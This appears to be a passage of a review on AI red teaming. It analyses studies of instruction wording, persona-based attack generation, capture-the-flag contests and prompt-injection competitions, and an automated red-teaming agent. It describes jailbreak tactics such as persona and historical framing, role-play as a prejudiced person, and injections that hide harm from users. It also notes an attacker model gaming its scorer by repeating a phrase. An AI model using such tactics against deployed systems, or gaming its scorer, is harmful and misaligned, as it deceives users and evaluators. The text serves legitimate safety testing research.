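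A language model then rewrote each of the five texts for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, to their bodies or property, and to their mental health) at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed version mentioned only physical harm, the next mentioned loss of life, and the most detailed added a request for instructions for making a particular poison.

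The same language model served as the attacker and wrote 100 prompts from each version. These prompts failed when sent unchanged, so the researchers used PAIR, an existing method in which the attacker rewrites a prompt after seeing the target's response. They planned 22,500 attacks (45 versions × 100 prompts × 5 openly available target models), but technical failures left 20,812 usable results. A judge model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success.

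### What changed the success rate

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The figures for detail are averages across types of harm, which showed quite different patterns. As the instructions became more detailed, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. The researchers think that naming a serious danger can make a model refuse. This fits the results for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, where attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and 5.3% with the most detailed ones.

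However, the levels differed in more than the amount of detail. At the lowest level, harm to autonomy meant losing control over one's decisions, identity or work. The medium level was about the misuse of intellectual property, and the highest added a request for a long passage from a novel. A tester who moved from the lowest level to the highest would be looking for a different fault. The lower success rate might only mean that models are better protected against reproducing copyrighted novels than against undermining users' independence.

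To explain the effect of length, the researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, while long ones give it material for a convincing cover story. Medium ones might restrict it without giving it enough material to compensate. The researchers offer a few sample attacks on one target, which illustrate this explanation but do not test it. The short text led to a plain request addressed to a game designer, while a longer one led to a request with an elaborate justification about security research. For physical harm, success rose with length, from 10.9% to 15.7%, with no drop for medium instructions. Once the researchers adjusted for the other differences between versions, short instructions also did better than long ones, the reverse of the order in the table.

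Examples were associated with the largest difference in success rate, an increase of more than seven percentage points. Definitions also make an abstract harm more concrete, but they were associated with a lower success rate. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may provoke a refusal.

The evidence for this is much weaker than one would expect from 20,812 results. The researchers recorded which of the five original texts had examples or definitions but did not add or remove any, and the rewritten versions matched the originals in this respect. Only the Anthropic and UK texts had examples, and only the Meta and UK texts defined the harm. The seven-point gap therefore comes from comparing two texts with three others. Anthropic's text also encouraged testers to be creative, and Meta's told them to avoid openly offensive wording and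 keep each message to 30 words. Any of these features could have caused the gap.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, which they do not name. It succeeded more often as an attacker and was harder to attack as a target. They report that their main findings held up, but the length of the instructions made no clear difference when they analysed the commercial model alone as a target. Also, when it was the attacker, the effects of examples and definitions were statistically clear only after the researchers stopped adjusting for other differences between the five original texts. That is what one would expect if the evidence for those two effects effectively comes from only five texts.

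### How much the wording matters

The researchers also compared how much the instructions and the target model affected the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Among the five open models, a typical change of target multiplied the odds by 1.31. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24, and a change of original text by 1.16, not counting the effects of examples and definitions. If 17% of attacks succeed to begin with, these changes would raise the figure to about 21%, 20% and 19%.

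On these numbers, the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model, but that depends on which models are compared. When the researchers added the commercial model, the variation between targets grew so much that a typical change of target would multiply or divide the odds by about 5.7. Starting again from 17%, the range is about 3.5% to 54%. Wording can change how models with similar defences compare, but it is unlikely to make a well-defended model look weak.

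The practical advice still holds despite these doubts. If an exercise reveals few faults, the organiser can rewrite the instructions and try again for much less than a more powerful attacker would cost. An organisation that cannot safely publish its instructions could still describe them under the thirteen headings.

### AI attackers and human readers

The five original texts were all written for people, but the experiment had no people follow any version of them. The effects on people could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

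Some of the guidance made little sense for an AI attacker. The Korean text included an instruction to consult a hint card if stuck, and a rewritten version kept it, although the attacker appears to have had no card. The text for security professionals gave a university contact for questions. A human tester could have asked one and might have changed tactics after the answer.

People may also use the same features differently. A beginner given one sample attack might keep copying it with small changes, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did with one sentence, while an experienced tester might ignore the sample. A language model can easily process long instructions, but a crowdworker paid by the task has a reason to skim them.

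Definitions could easily be more useful to people than they were to the AI attacker. If a definition makes an AI attacker refuse, an organiser learns nothing about human testers, who have already agreed to do the work. In Meta's exercise, people also had to mark each reply as acceptable or not, and a definition would help with that. In the simulation, a judge model did the marking, so a definition could not improve the tester's judgement.

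Earlier research on creative work is also inconclusive. Telling people to "be creative" can help them produce more or better ideas, but the effect depends on the task and the rest of the instructions. The researchers hope their simulations will lead to studies with people. One simple study would randomly split crowdworkers into two groups, give both the same text but only one group examples, and count how many different faults each group found, since counting all successes would reward repeating the same trick.

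### How a persona changes a prompt

Many automated red-teaming programs start with a set of harmful requests and have a language model rewrite each one. RainbowPlus, the program that Deng and colleagues built on, combines a category of risk with a style of attack, such as deliberate misspelling. Their method also gives the language model a description of a person, and the model rewrites the request to suit that person. An earlier *PersonaTeaming* paper (2025) presented this automated method, and the 2026 study added an interface for human testers.

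To test the kettle shop's chatbot, an ordinary rewriting program might misspell a demand for a refund. A program given the persona of a retired accountant might instead write a formal letter that cites dates and receipt numbers. If the persona were a student who is short of rent, the program would probably write a plea. Nobody has to list pleading as a style of attack, because the language model can infer it from the student's circumstances.

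The study used two types of persona, expert red teamers and ordinary users. The expert descriptions focus on professional background, skills and motives, while the ordinary-user descriptions include details such as religion, political views and wealth. The researchers wrote two expert personas, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two ordinary-user personas, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In one successful attack, the mother persona led to a worried parent's question about keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions.

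The program can also invent personas as it runs. It proposes a new one for a request, and a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how well the new persona and the current one suit that request. The program keeps the persona with the higher score. It keeps the new one in a tie, which stops one successful persona from dominating a long run.

### More successes or more variety

Deng and colleagues tested the method on six models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5 families. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The tests used up to 150 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. They measured variety as 1 minus the overlap in the prompts' wording, so a higher score means less repetition. The table gives averages across the six models.

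| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist persona raised the success rate by 68%, but a program that always writes as the same person tends to repeat itself. The generated experts raised the success rate less but produced more varied prompts, and they did better than RainbowPlus on both success rate and variety. Generated ordinary users produced the most variety but hardly raised the success rate. Prompts written with either of the handwritten ordinary users succeeded less often than prompts written with no persona.

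A team that wants to know whether a model can be broken at all might reasonably choose the revisionist, while one that wants to explore unfamiliar risks would do better with generated personas. The revisionist worked by moving harmful requests into the past, and many of RainbowPlus's own successful prompts also used historical settings. Its advantage may therefore have little to do with being a persona, and may come from making the program use one effective trick more often.

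Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives make attacks more successful and that details of everyday life make them more varied. The table is consistent with this, but the two types of persona differ in several ways. A better test would add a motive to one persona, such as the yoga instructor, and change nothing else.

The variety score also measures differences in wording, not in ideas. If the program used the same excuse for a plumber, a nurse and a pilot, the prompts would share few words but reveal only one weakness. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, judged the results and was one of the six targets, so any blind spot it has could affect every stage.

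Personas based on race, religion or wealth can turn into caricatures. One of the practitioners who later tried the tool said that most of its prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Deng and colleagues recommend describing a person's situation, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of a group's supposed traits. For high-stakes subjects, they want someone from the community to review the persona or help write it. They also want reports to include the personas that did not elicit harmful output, so that nobody reads the results as a ranking of dangerous identities.

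### Eleven practitioners try the tool

In the interface, PersonaTeaming Playground, testers could describe a persona in their own words, choose some harmful requests and receive rewritten versions. They could then edit these by hand or ask an AI model for suggestions. In April 2026, the HEARTS workshop's organisers listed a related idea, role prompts for red teamers, among the aids that people might develop.

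Eleven people who evaluate and red-team generative AI in industry tried the Playground. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts. The participants spent about ten minutes rewriting three harmful requests by hand. They then spent about ten minutes with a tool that offered ready-made categories of risk and styles of attack, and then about thirty with the Playground. Everyone followed this order and thought aloud throughout. A ten-minute interview came last.

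Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually mentioning hobbies such as cooking, hiking or video games. When they wrote about somebody else, they tended to list skills. One participant invented a spy called Jake, who spoke three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow.

All the participants were surprised by the prompts the tool generated from their own descriptions. A product designer wrote a persona in the first person, and the tool produced a successful request for a speech against accessible design, from someone frustrated by how long such design took. Other prompts were unrealistic but still gave people ideas. The AI suggestions helped in much the same way. One participant compared using them to brainstorming cocktail recipes, where you can take an idea without following the recipe.

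Participants who wrote as "I" were less willing to push towards harmful content. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," and found that writing about a third person felt more like an experiment. The only participant who never wrote as "I" preferred fictional characters. Writing about somebody else creates distance, much like de-roling, an actors' technique that Pendse and colleagues suggested for red teamers.

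This gives organisers an easy option to try, but the study did not measure distress, so it cannot show that writing in the third person protects anyone. The approach could also make the tests less realistic, because an invented spy is a poor guide to what a tired customer would type. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

### What the user study can and cannot show

Editing the tool's prompts by hand made up about a third of everything participants did in the study, and writing personas less than a quarter. Participants who edited more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine further edits and succeeded four times. The person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded.

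Deng and colleagues conclude that testers would do better to keep working on promising prompts than to write more personas. The advice is sensible, but the correlations only weakly support it. Each edit gives a tester another chance to succeed, so people who edit more should succeed more often even if their edits are no better than anyone else's. Someone who keeps writing personas also has less time for editing. The study had only 11 people, so the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94.

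The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. By the time participants reached the Playground, they had practised for about twenty minutes and seen a list of attack styles. They then had three times as long with it as with either of the other methods. Practice, the earlier list or the extra time could explain any improvement. Tiredness could also have hidden some of the tool's benefit. The study had no control group that spent the same total time writing prompts by hand.

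Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the Playground from the effect of the order, but they still write that interacting with automated methods led to more effective red teaming overall. That is a stronger claim than their design supports. The study shows that practitioners could use the tool and that it gave them ideas they said they would not have had, but it does not show that they found more faults, or more serious ones, than they would have without it.

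The interviews are still useful for anyone building such a tool. Several participants wanted it to draw on real incidents their companies had recorded. One wanted it to highlight words likely to trigger a model's filters. Another, who had written a journalist persona, wanted the tool to work out a journalist's goals, such as exposing wrongdoing, instead of just rewording the request. Two saw the tool as a cheap alternative when no human testers were available, but participants broadly agreed that it should not replace people.

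### Hint cards for beginners

Simpler aids may be enough for testers who have never attacked a model. Kim and colleagues gave their 20 Korean testers a card with six strategies, each with an example about an unrelated subject so that testers would not just copy it. Most kept the card open while they worked and filled in the strategies with their own experiences. One ignored the card and looked up academic research on jailbreaks.

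The most popular strategy, having the chatbot play a prejudiced person such as an interviewer, succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts. In Deng and colleagues' method, the persona belongs instead to the imagined sender. Asking the chatbot to report what society thinks, as if this were neutral information, succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts.

The testers also came up with a method that was not on the card. They asked the chatbot to make its replies harsher, and this worked all nine times. It may not be the best method, since a tester would probably try it only after the chatbot had begun to cooperate. But it shows that a short list of strategies need not stop beginners from inventing their own.

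Testers said the card helped them get a feel for the task, but they wanted examples about the stereotype they were testing, or prompts that had worked for other participants. Such examples might well help a beginner get a first success, but they might also lead everyone to attack in the same way, which would defeat the purpose of recruiting people for their different experiences. Everyone in the study received the card, so we don't know how the testers would have done without it.

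### Maps of prompts already tried

Professionals, by contrast, often have hundreds or thousands of old prompts and need to know what is missing. PyRIT and similar toolkits can store and resend prompts, but gaps are hard to see in a long list. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents Amplio, a tool that displays each prompt as a dot on a map, with similar prompts close together. A tester can look for a sparse area and generate prompts to fill it.

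To do this with Amplio, the tester can add a concept to an existing prompt, blend two prompts, or ask a language model for variations. Eighteen professional red teamers at Apple tried all three methods on 1,000 prompts from an Anthropic collection, with about eight minutes for each method. Unlike Deng and colleagues, the researchers varied the order of the methods, so practice is less likely to have favoured one of them.

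The 18 testers generated 1,218 new prompts, an average of 68 each in about 24 minutes, and deleted about three each. They rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use. Fourteen preferred asking the language model, and some liked blending because it produced combinations they had not expected. But seven found that blending sometimes produced results that didn't match what they wanted, and six ran into refusals from the language model. One complained that the model's variations kept the same sentence structure.

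These figures measure how quickly people could produce prompts and whether they liked doing it, but not whether the prompts made any model misbehave. The researchers compared the three methods with one another, not with the testers' usual way of working.

Not every gap on the map is worth filling. The software describes each prompt with 768 numbers and reduces these to two dimensions, which inevitably distorts some distances. Some gaps may also be empty because nobody would write a prompt that belongs there. When one tester blended a question about state income tax with one about getting a dog drunk, the result was a question about whether someone in a state who didn't know how to get a dog drunk should first learn about responsible pet care.

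### Turning a failure into a lasting test

A new prompt is most useful if someone reruns it after the developers change the system. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose, though it is for application developers rather than red teamers. The tool suggests messages that an application might handle badly. When the developer marks a reply as wrong and explains why, the tool generates similar cases for the developer to label and helps revise the application's instructions. It then compares replies from before and after the revision and keeps every labelled case for later tests.

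If the kettle shop's developer marked "you should see the money soon" as an unauthorised promise, the tool might propose tests in which other customers ask when their money will arrive. The developer would have to decide which replies counted as unauthorised promises, and would then have clearer instructions as well as a set of tests.

Lee and Kahng compared their workflow with a baseline in a controlled study of 16 people. Participants wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets with the new workflow, and they were more satisfied with it. Their revisions also changed the model's behaviour more consistently. The comparison makes the evidence for this tool stronger than the evidence for the hint card, Amplio or the Playground. But the participants were refining an application according to their own policy. Red teamers often look for harms that the people who wrote the policy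 never considered, and the study did not test whether the tool helps with that.

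## People and programs compared in security contests

People and programs can be compared more directly in security contests than in most studies of testing tools, because success has a fixed definition and the organiser's computers record every attempt. Many contests use a format called capture the flag, in which the organiser hides a secret string of characters, the flag, and players try to extract it.

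### Crucible's players and puzzles

Dreadnode, a company that sells automated security testing, runs a free site of such puzzles called Crucible. In some, a chatbot has instructions to keep the flag secret. In others, the model can query a database or run commands on a computer, and the player has to misuse that access. Players can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which the site supplies sample code.

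In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and their colleagues at Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

Half the players sent 18 attempts or fewer, while one sent 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts. 41% of players never solved a puzzle. More players connected from Singapore than from any other country, probably because a government technology agency there had used Crucible for a contest. Most of the puzzles ran on outdated models such as GPT-3.5, so the success rates are weak evidence of how hard current systems are to attack.

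### What the 69.5% counts

The figure describes pairs of one user and one puzzle. A pair counts as a success if the user ever solved the puzzle, however many attempts it took. Of the 347 pairs with any automation, 160 were purely automated, and 123 of those (76.9%) succeeded. The other 187 mixed automated and manual work, and 118 of those (63.1%) succeeded. In total, 241 of the 347 pairs succeeded, or 69.5%.

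Mulla and colleagues are less clear about how common automation was. They describe their figure of 5.2% as the share of users in one place and the share of attacks in another, but it fits neither description well. It may be the share of user-puzzle pairs. Users tried an average of 3.96 puzzles each, which comes to about 6,629 pairs, and 347 is 5.2% of that.

The share of attacks was far higher. The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts for automated work and 8.0 for manual work. It labels them as per session, which cannot be right because the 868 automated sessions would then contain more attempts than the whole data set. If they are averages per pair, they imply a total of about 214,200 attempts, almost exactly the real one. Pairs with some automation therefore produced about three-quarters of all attempts on the site.

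### Why the users who automated did better

Automation's higher success rate is unlikely to be the result of people automating their work on easier puzzles. The paper's puzzle-by-puzzle figures show that automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, though on many of them only a handful of people had used it. If the manual users had tackled the same mix of puzzles as those who automated, their success rate would have been about 48%, hardly different from the 47.6% they achieved.

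Persistence is a more serious problem for the comparison, because extra tries raise the success rate even if a script's messages are no better than a person's. At a 1% chance per message, eight messages would solve a puzzle about 8% of the time and 472 would solve it about 99% of the time. Part of this difference is a real benefit of automation, since the main reason to automate is to send more messages. But a person who writes a script has already decided to keep going, while many manual users probably typed a few messages and left.

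Skill may matter too, because users chose their own methods, and those who could write a script quickly may also have known more about attacking models. Mulla and colleagues did not compare the same people's results with and without automation, a comparison that would have reduced this difference in skill.

The way sessions were sorted adds more uncertainty. The researchers did not ask users how they had worked. They labelled a session manual if it had ten requests or fewer, and automated if it had more than 1,000 in total or more than 40 in any minute. They trained a classifier to pick out sessions that were likely automated among the rest, and two AI models then classified those. One model identified 580 automated sessions and the other 881. The researchers say they counted a session as automated if either model did, which should give at least 881, but their final number is 868. They acknowledge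 that the method probably labels some manual sessions as automated. Because sessions with few requests were labelled manual, anyone who gave up early was also probably counted as a manual failure.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategies and programs carry them out. The advice is sensible, but their results do not particularly support it, since attempts that mixed manual and automated work succeeded less often than purely automated ones. That may only be because people turned to a script after failing by hand, and so mixed the two methods on puzzles they found hard. The same kind of self-selection makes it difficult to attribute the whole 22-point advantage to automation. The conclusion also suits Dreadnode's business, although the company published enough detail for readers to check it.

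### Where people were faster

When manual users solved a puzzle, their median time was 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes for automated work. By these medians, manual users were nearly eight times as fast, though the paper reports 5.2 times. In one example, a player got a flag on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game. An automated session on a different puzzle failed 613 times before a small misspelling worked.

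Mulla and colleagues warn that selection also affects the solve times. People don't write programs for puzzles they have already solved by hand in two minutes, so nearly all the quick successes are manual.

The speed advantage varied by type of puzzle, but not in the way the paper's conclusions suggest. Automation was faster by a median of 12 minutes on puzzles that connected a model to another system, such as a database. People were faster by 13 minutes on puzzles that called for systematic search, which the paper elsewhere describes as automation's strength. Some of the examples are also doubtful. The paper reports that automation solved a database puzzle called popcorn in half the time that manual work took, but its table lists no manual solution to that puzzle.

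### AI agents on the same puzzles

Users in this study mostly supplied their own automation, and a person still had to decide what to try. For *AIRTBench*, published in June 2025, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) tested 12 AI models without a human player. They gave the models the instructions and starter code that people receive, and let them write and run programs against 70 Crucible puzzles. Most models had ten runs at each puzzle, with up to 100 steps per run.

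The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 puzzles at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39. Across all 12 models, the success rate was 31.7% on easy puzzles, 10.7% on medium ones and 1.8% on hard ones. These rates reflect what models could do in early 2025, and far more capable ones have appeared since.

The puzzles that defeated the agents were not always the ones that defeated people.

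| Puzzle | People who solved it | Average human time | Models that solved it | Models' times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | 148 of 180 | 41.6 hours | 9 of 12 | 0.4 to 1.4 minutes |
| whatistheflag4 | 41 of 73 | 11.5 hours | 8 of 12 | 1.6 to 19.9 minutes |
| turtle | 4 of 69 | 1,296.5 hours | 3 of 12 | 0.3 to 18.4 minutes |
| extractor2 | 99 of 444 | 49.9 hours | None | – |
| popcorn | 10 of 26 | 77.3 hours | None | – |
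| brig1 | 5 of 90 | 2,439.9 hours | None | – |

More than a fifth of the people who tried extractor2 solved it, but no model did in any run. Three models solved turtle, which only 6% of people solved, and each found a different weakness. An organisation using both people and agents might therefore have found more than with either alone, at least with the models of the time.

The agents also submitted 73,182 wrong flags, an average of almost nine per run. Some were plainly guesses, and a few contained remarks about giving up. A wrong flag does no harm on Crucible, because the site checks it at once. Outside a contest, someone would have to check each claimed discovery.

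### Minutes against hours

Dawson and colleagues report that agents solve in minutes what typically takes people hours or days, and that agents are more than 5,000 times faster on hard puzzles. The human times in the table do not support such a comparison.

The AIRTBench paper does not state whether the human times include breaks. In the earlier study of the same site, Mulla and colleagues counted all the time between a user's first attempt and the successful one, including any pauses. If AIRTBench used the same method, someone who first tried a puzzle on Friday and solved it on Monday would be recorded as taking about 70 hours. The times very likely do include breaks, because the average for brig1 is more than 100 days, and nobody works on a puzzle continuously for that long.

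Averages make the problem worse, because a few people who return weeks later can raise the average far above the time most people took. For whatistheflag4, Mulla and colleagues give an average manual time of 321 hours but a median of 3.9 minutes. Of the eight models that solved this puzzle in AIRTBench, five took longer than 3.9 minutes. The two studies cover different groups of users, so the comparison is inexact, but the typical person who solved this puzzle seems to have been about as fast as the models.

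The models' times are also incomplete because they cover only successful runs. If a model succeeds once in ten runs, the reported time leaves out the nine failed runs. A fairer measure would be the total working time, or the total cost, for each puzzle solved.

The agents look cheap compared with people, even without the exaggerated times. A run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $6.70 on average, so ten runs at a puzzle would cost $67. That is less than half an hour's pay for the red team engineer Anthropic advertised for in 2026. Costs varied widely, though, and one failed run cost $133.

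### Evidence from ordinary hacking contests

Later evidence from conventional computer security contests suggests that AI agents have become competitive with at least some human teams. These contests involve software flaws and hidden data, so they are only indirect evidence about red teaming AI. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an AI system that came first in a four-hour student contest at Florida State University in November 2025. It scored 215 points, and the best two human teams scored 205 and 200. A ten-point lead in one event does not establish that the system was better, and the paper claims only to show that such a win is feasible.

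People still contributed on difficult problems. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams faced a puzzle based on unfamiliar hardware. One team of people working with AI solved the whole first part, getting further than any AI-only team. Another mixed team made no progress. People who only copied the puzzle's text into the AI system did no better than the system alone, which suggests that the first team got further because of its members' own knowledge.

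### Prize contests and the people who enter them

The largest collections of human attacks on AI agents come from contests run by Gray Swan with government institutes and developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers hid the models' names. Entrants tried to make agents leak private data, take forbidden actions or otherwise break their rules in 44 scenarios. AI judges gave the first verdict on each claimed success, and experts from the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed appeals.

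Gray Swan paid $171,800 in prizes to 161 people, and more than nine in ten entrants received nothing. The top ten received about $53,700, or 31% of the money, and the other 151 winners averaged about $780. The top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute, which for some may have been worth more than the cash. The top five each had 924 distinct successes, probably the most available, so they were ranked by speed.

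This is cheap testing for sponsors. The prize money was less than ten cents per attempt, while Anthropic's crowdworkers cost at least $1.54 per conversation in 2022. This excludes the cost of running the contest, and a contest attempt may be much shorter than a conversation. Even so, the organisers got a lot of unpaid work from people who hoped to win.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 entrants attacked AI agents through prompt injection. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful without its final reply revealing this to the user. Of their 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

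The top 50 entrants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each. The other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes.

Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to a small number of skilled participants, but persistence could equally explain the figures. If the leading entrants' share of the attempts matched their share of the successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. The figures still do not rule out a difference in skill, because the leading entrants may have chosen harder targets, and the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the 50 with the most successes.

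The attacks themselves provide better evidence of individual ingenuity. The researchers looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes and found five families of them. One person contributed all the attacks in the most widely effective family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four families also came from a single person each. Without those four people, the contest might have had a similar number of successes but missed some of its most important findings.

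*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes the general case for such contests. Real attackers adapt to each target, so a fixed set of test attacks goes out of date, while contest entrants keep looking for new ones. CAISI helped to analyse this contest and received its data, so it is not a disinterested judge, but the argument is sound and would apply equally to a program that adapts its attacks.

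Sponsors have kept paying for human entrants as automated tools have improved. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists five more rounds of the same contest between early 2026 and August. Reflection also co-sponsored a three-week bug bounty in which people attack the agent products that customers use. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge and a redesigned site meant to attract people from more backgrounds.

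### People and a program on the same 29 tasks

Neither of Gray Swan's two contests compared people with a program under the same conditions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) came closer. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested whether 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection could withstand attackers who adapted to them. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

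They also held an online contest with more than 500 entrants. The top seven shared $14,600, of which the winner received $8,000. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, and anyone could take over that prize by finding a shorter one.

Nasr and colleagues compared these entrants with a program that uses a language model to rewrite earlier attacks. The program scores the results, keeps the promising ones and repeats the process. In 29 scenarios that both the program and the entrants attacked, the program succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 tries at each. At least one entrant succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that organisations cannot yet rely entirely on automated methods.

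The crowd found attacks the program missed, but this doesn't show that a typical tester would beat the program. Several hundred people may have tried a given scenario, and the crowd was credited with a success if any one of them succeeded, while the program ran only once on each scenario. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of the scenarios (1 − 0.31³). The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues also expect repeated runs to help considerably.

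Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program did better than the other two people. On this evidence, the program was roughly as good as a committed contest entrant in 2025. Three people are too few for a more precise comparison, and they were probably more persistent than most entrants.

The conditions differed in ways that could favour either side. Entrants earned more points for shorter attacks and had to let the agent finish the user's original task, while the program only had to cause the harm. However, the researchers ignored whether the agent finished the user's task when they counted human successes for the comparison. Entrants could also decide how much effort to put into each scenario. Some entries may not have been handmade, since Nasr and colleagues suspect that some entrants used scripts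 to submit attacks repeatedly.

Some of the contest's results show how much uneven effort can distort a success rate. Attacks on one Gemini model succeeded 9.3% of the time with no added defence and 23.8% of the time with a filter meant to stop them. The filter is very unlikely to have made the model that much weaker. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or entrants worked out an attack on one and reused it on the other.

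One weakness of programs is that they can learn to score well without breaking the target. In one of the automated tests, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. A comparison that leaves out this checking understates the human work that automation requires.

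Nasr and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have every person make the same number of attempts on every scenario. That would even out the effort, but the choice of limit would still affect who wins. A limit of 50 messages favours people, who think between attempts, while a limit of one hour favours a program that can send thousands. For an organisation choosing between people and a program, the cost per distinct, confirmed fault would be more useful than the result under either limit.

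## An AI agent that runs the tests, and the dispute over automating the work

The program that Nasr and colleagues compared with contest entrants used one language model to attack another. Perez, Huang and colleagues had tried an early version of this at DeepMind, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. After further training, the question-writing model got offensive answers more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Paid human testers had used openly offensive questions far more often than the model did. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and programs find different failures, and offered their method as a complement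 to manual testing.

### A session with Dreadnode's agent

With toolkits such as PyRIT, a person has to choose the attacks, combine them in code and interpret the output. Dheekonda and colleagues at Dreadnode, the company that runs the Crucible puzzles, built an AI agent that does these jobs in response to typed instructions. Its catalogue has more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways to alter a prompt and 130 scorers.

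A tester starts a session by typing a goal, such as finding out whether the kettle shop's chatbot will promise a refund. They can also name the attack method and the number of rounds, as the operator does in the paper's main example. Testers who don't know the methods can ask the agent for a recommendation, and it might suggest longer conversations if the chatbot has resisted single messages. Testers still need to word the goal carefully, because the wording of instructions may affect an AI attacker's success rate.

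The agent then writes a program for the test and runs it. An attacker model sends the chatbot a message, a scorer rates the reply from 0 to 1 for how fully the chatbot complied, and the attacker revises the message and tries again. The system records every message, reply and score, which automates the most tedious part of documentation. The tester can read the program, change it or rerun it later.

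The system then writes a report that lists each apparent fault, with the prompt and the reply as evidence, and rates its severity from the score and the type of harm. It also links each fault to published lists of AI risks and can export the report as a PDF for managers. The links depend on the type of goal and attack, not on what the chatbot wrote, so they save clerical work but add no evidence that the fault is real.

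The tester then reviews the findings. If the scorer has counted "you should see the money soon" as a refund promise, the tester can reclassify the reply as a partial success or a refusal, change its severity and give a reason. The system then recalculates the totals. The tester can also ask for another method without describing the chatbot again.

Dheekonda and colleagues leave people to decide what to test, what the findings mean and how much risk is acceptable. The tester in the kettle test therefore still makes most of the judgements but no longer has to do most of the technical work. This could help linguists and other specialists who do not program.

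### The trial on Llama Scout

To demonstrate the agent, Dheekonda and colleagues tested Llama Scout, a Meta model, with 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The operator wrote no code. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, which took 7,727 tries, and reported a success rate of about 85%.

That figure appears to include refusals. The system recorded 573 findings from the 674 attacks (85%), but it classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes. It classed the other 253 as refusals. The 421 full and partial successes match the number of findings it rated medium severity or higher, so the remaining 152 findings, all of low severity, are probably attacks it had classed as refusals. Without them, the success rate would be 62.5%, even counting the partial successes.

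The rates for individual attack methods are also hard to interpret. The paper reports 96% for one method and 100% for each of the other two, which could not average 85% if all the figures counted the same thing. The 96% and 100% rates may be the share of goals that each method achieved at least once. The target was also not difficult to attack, since by the paper's measure 80% of attacks succeeded without any of the special changes to the prompt.

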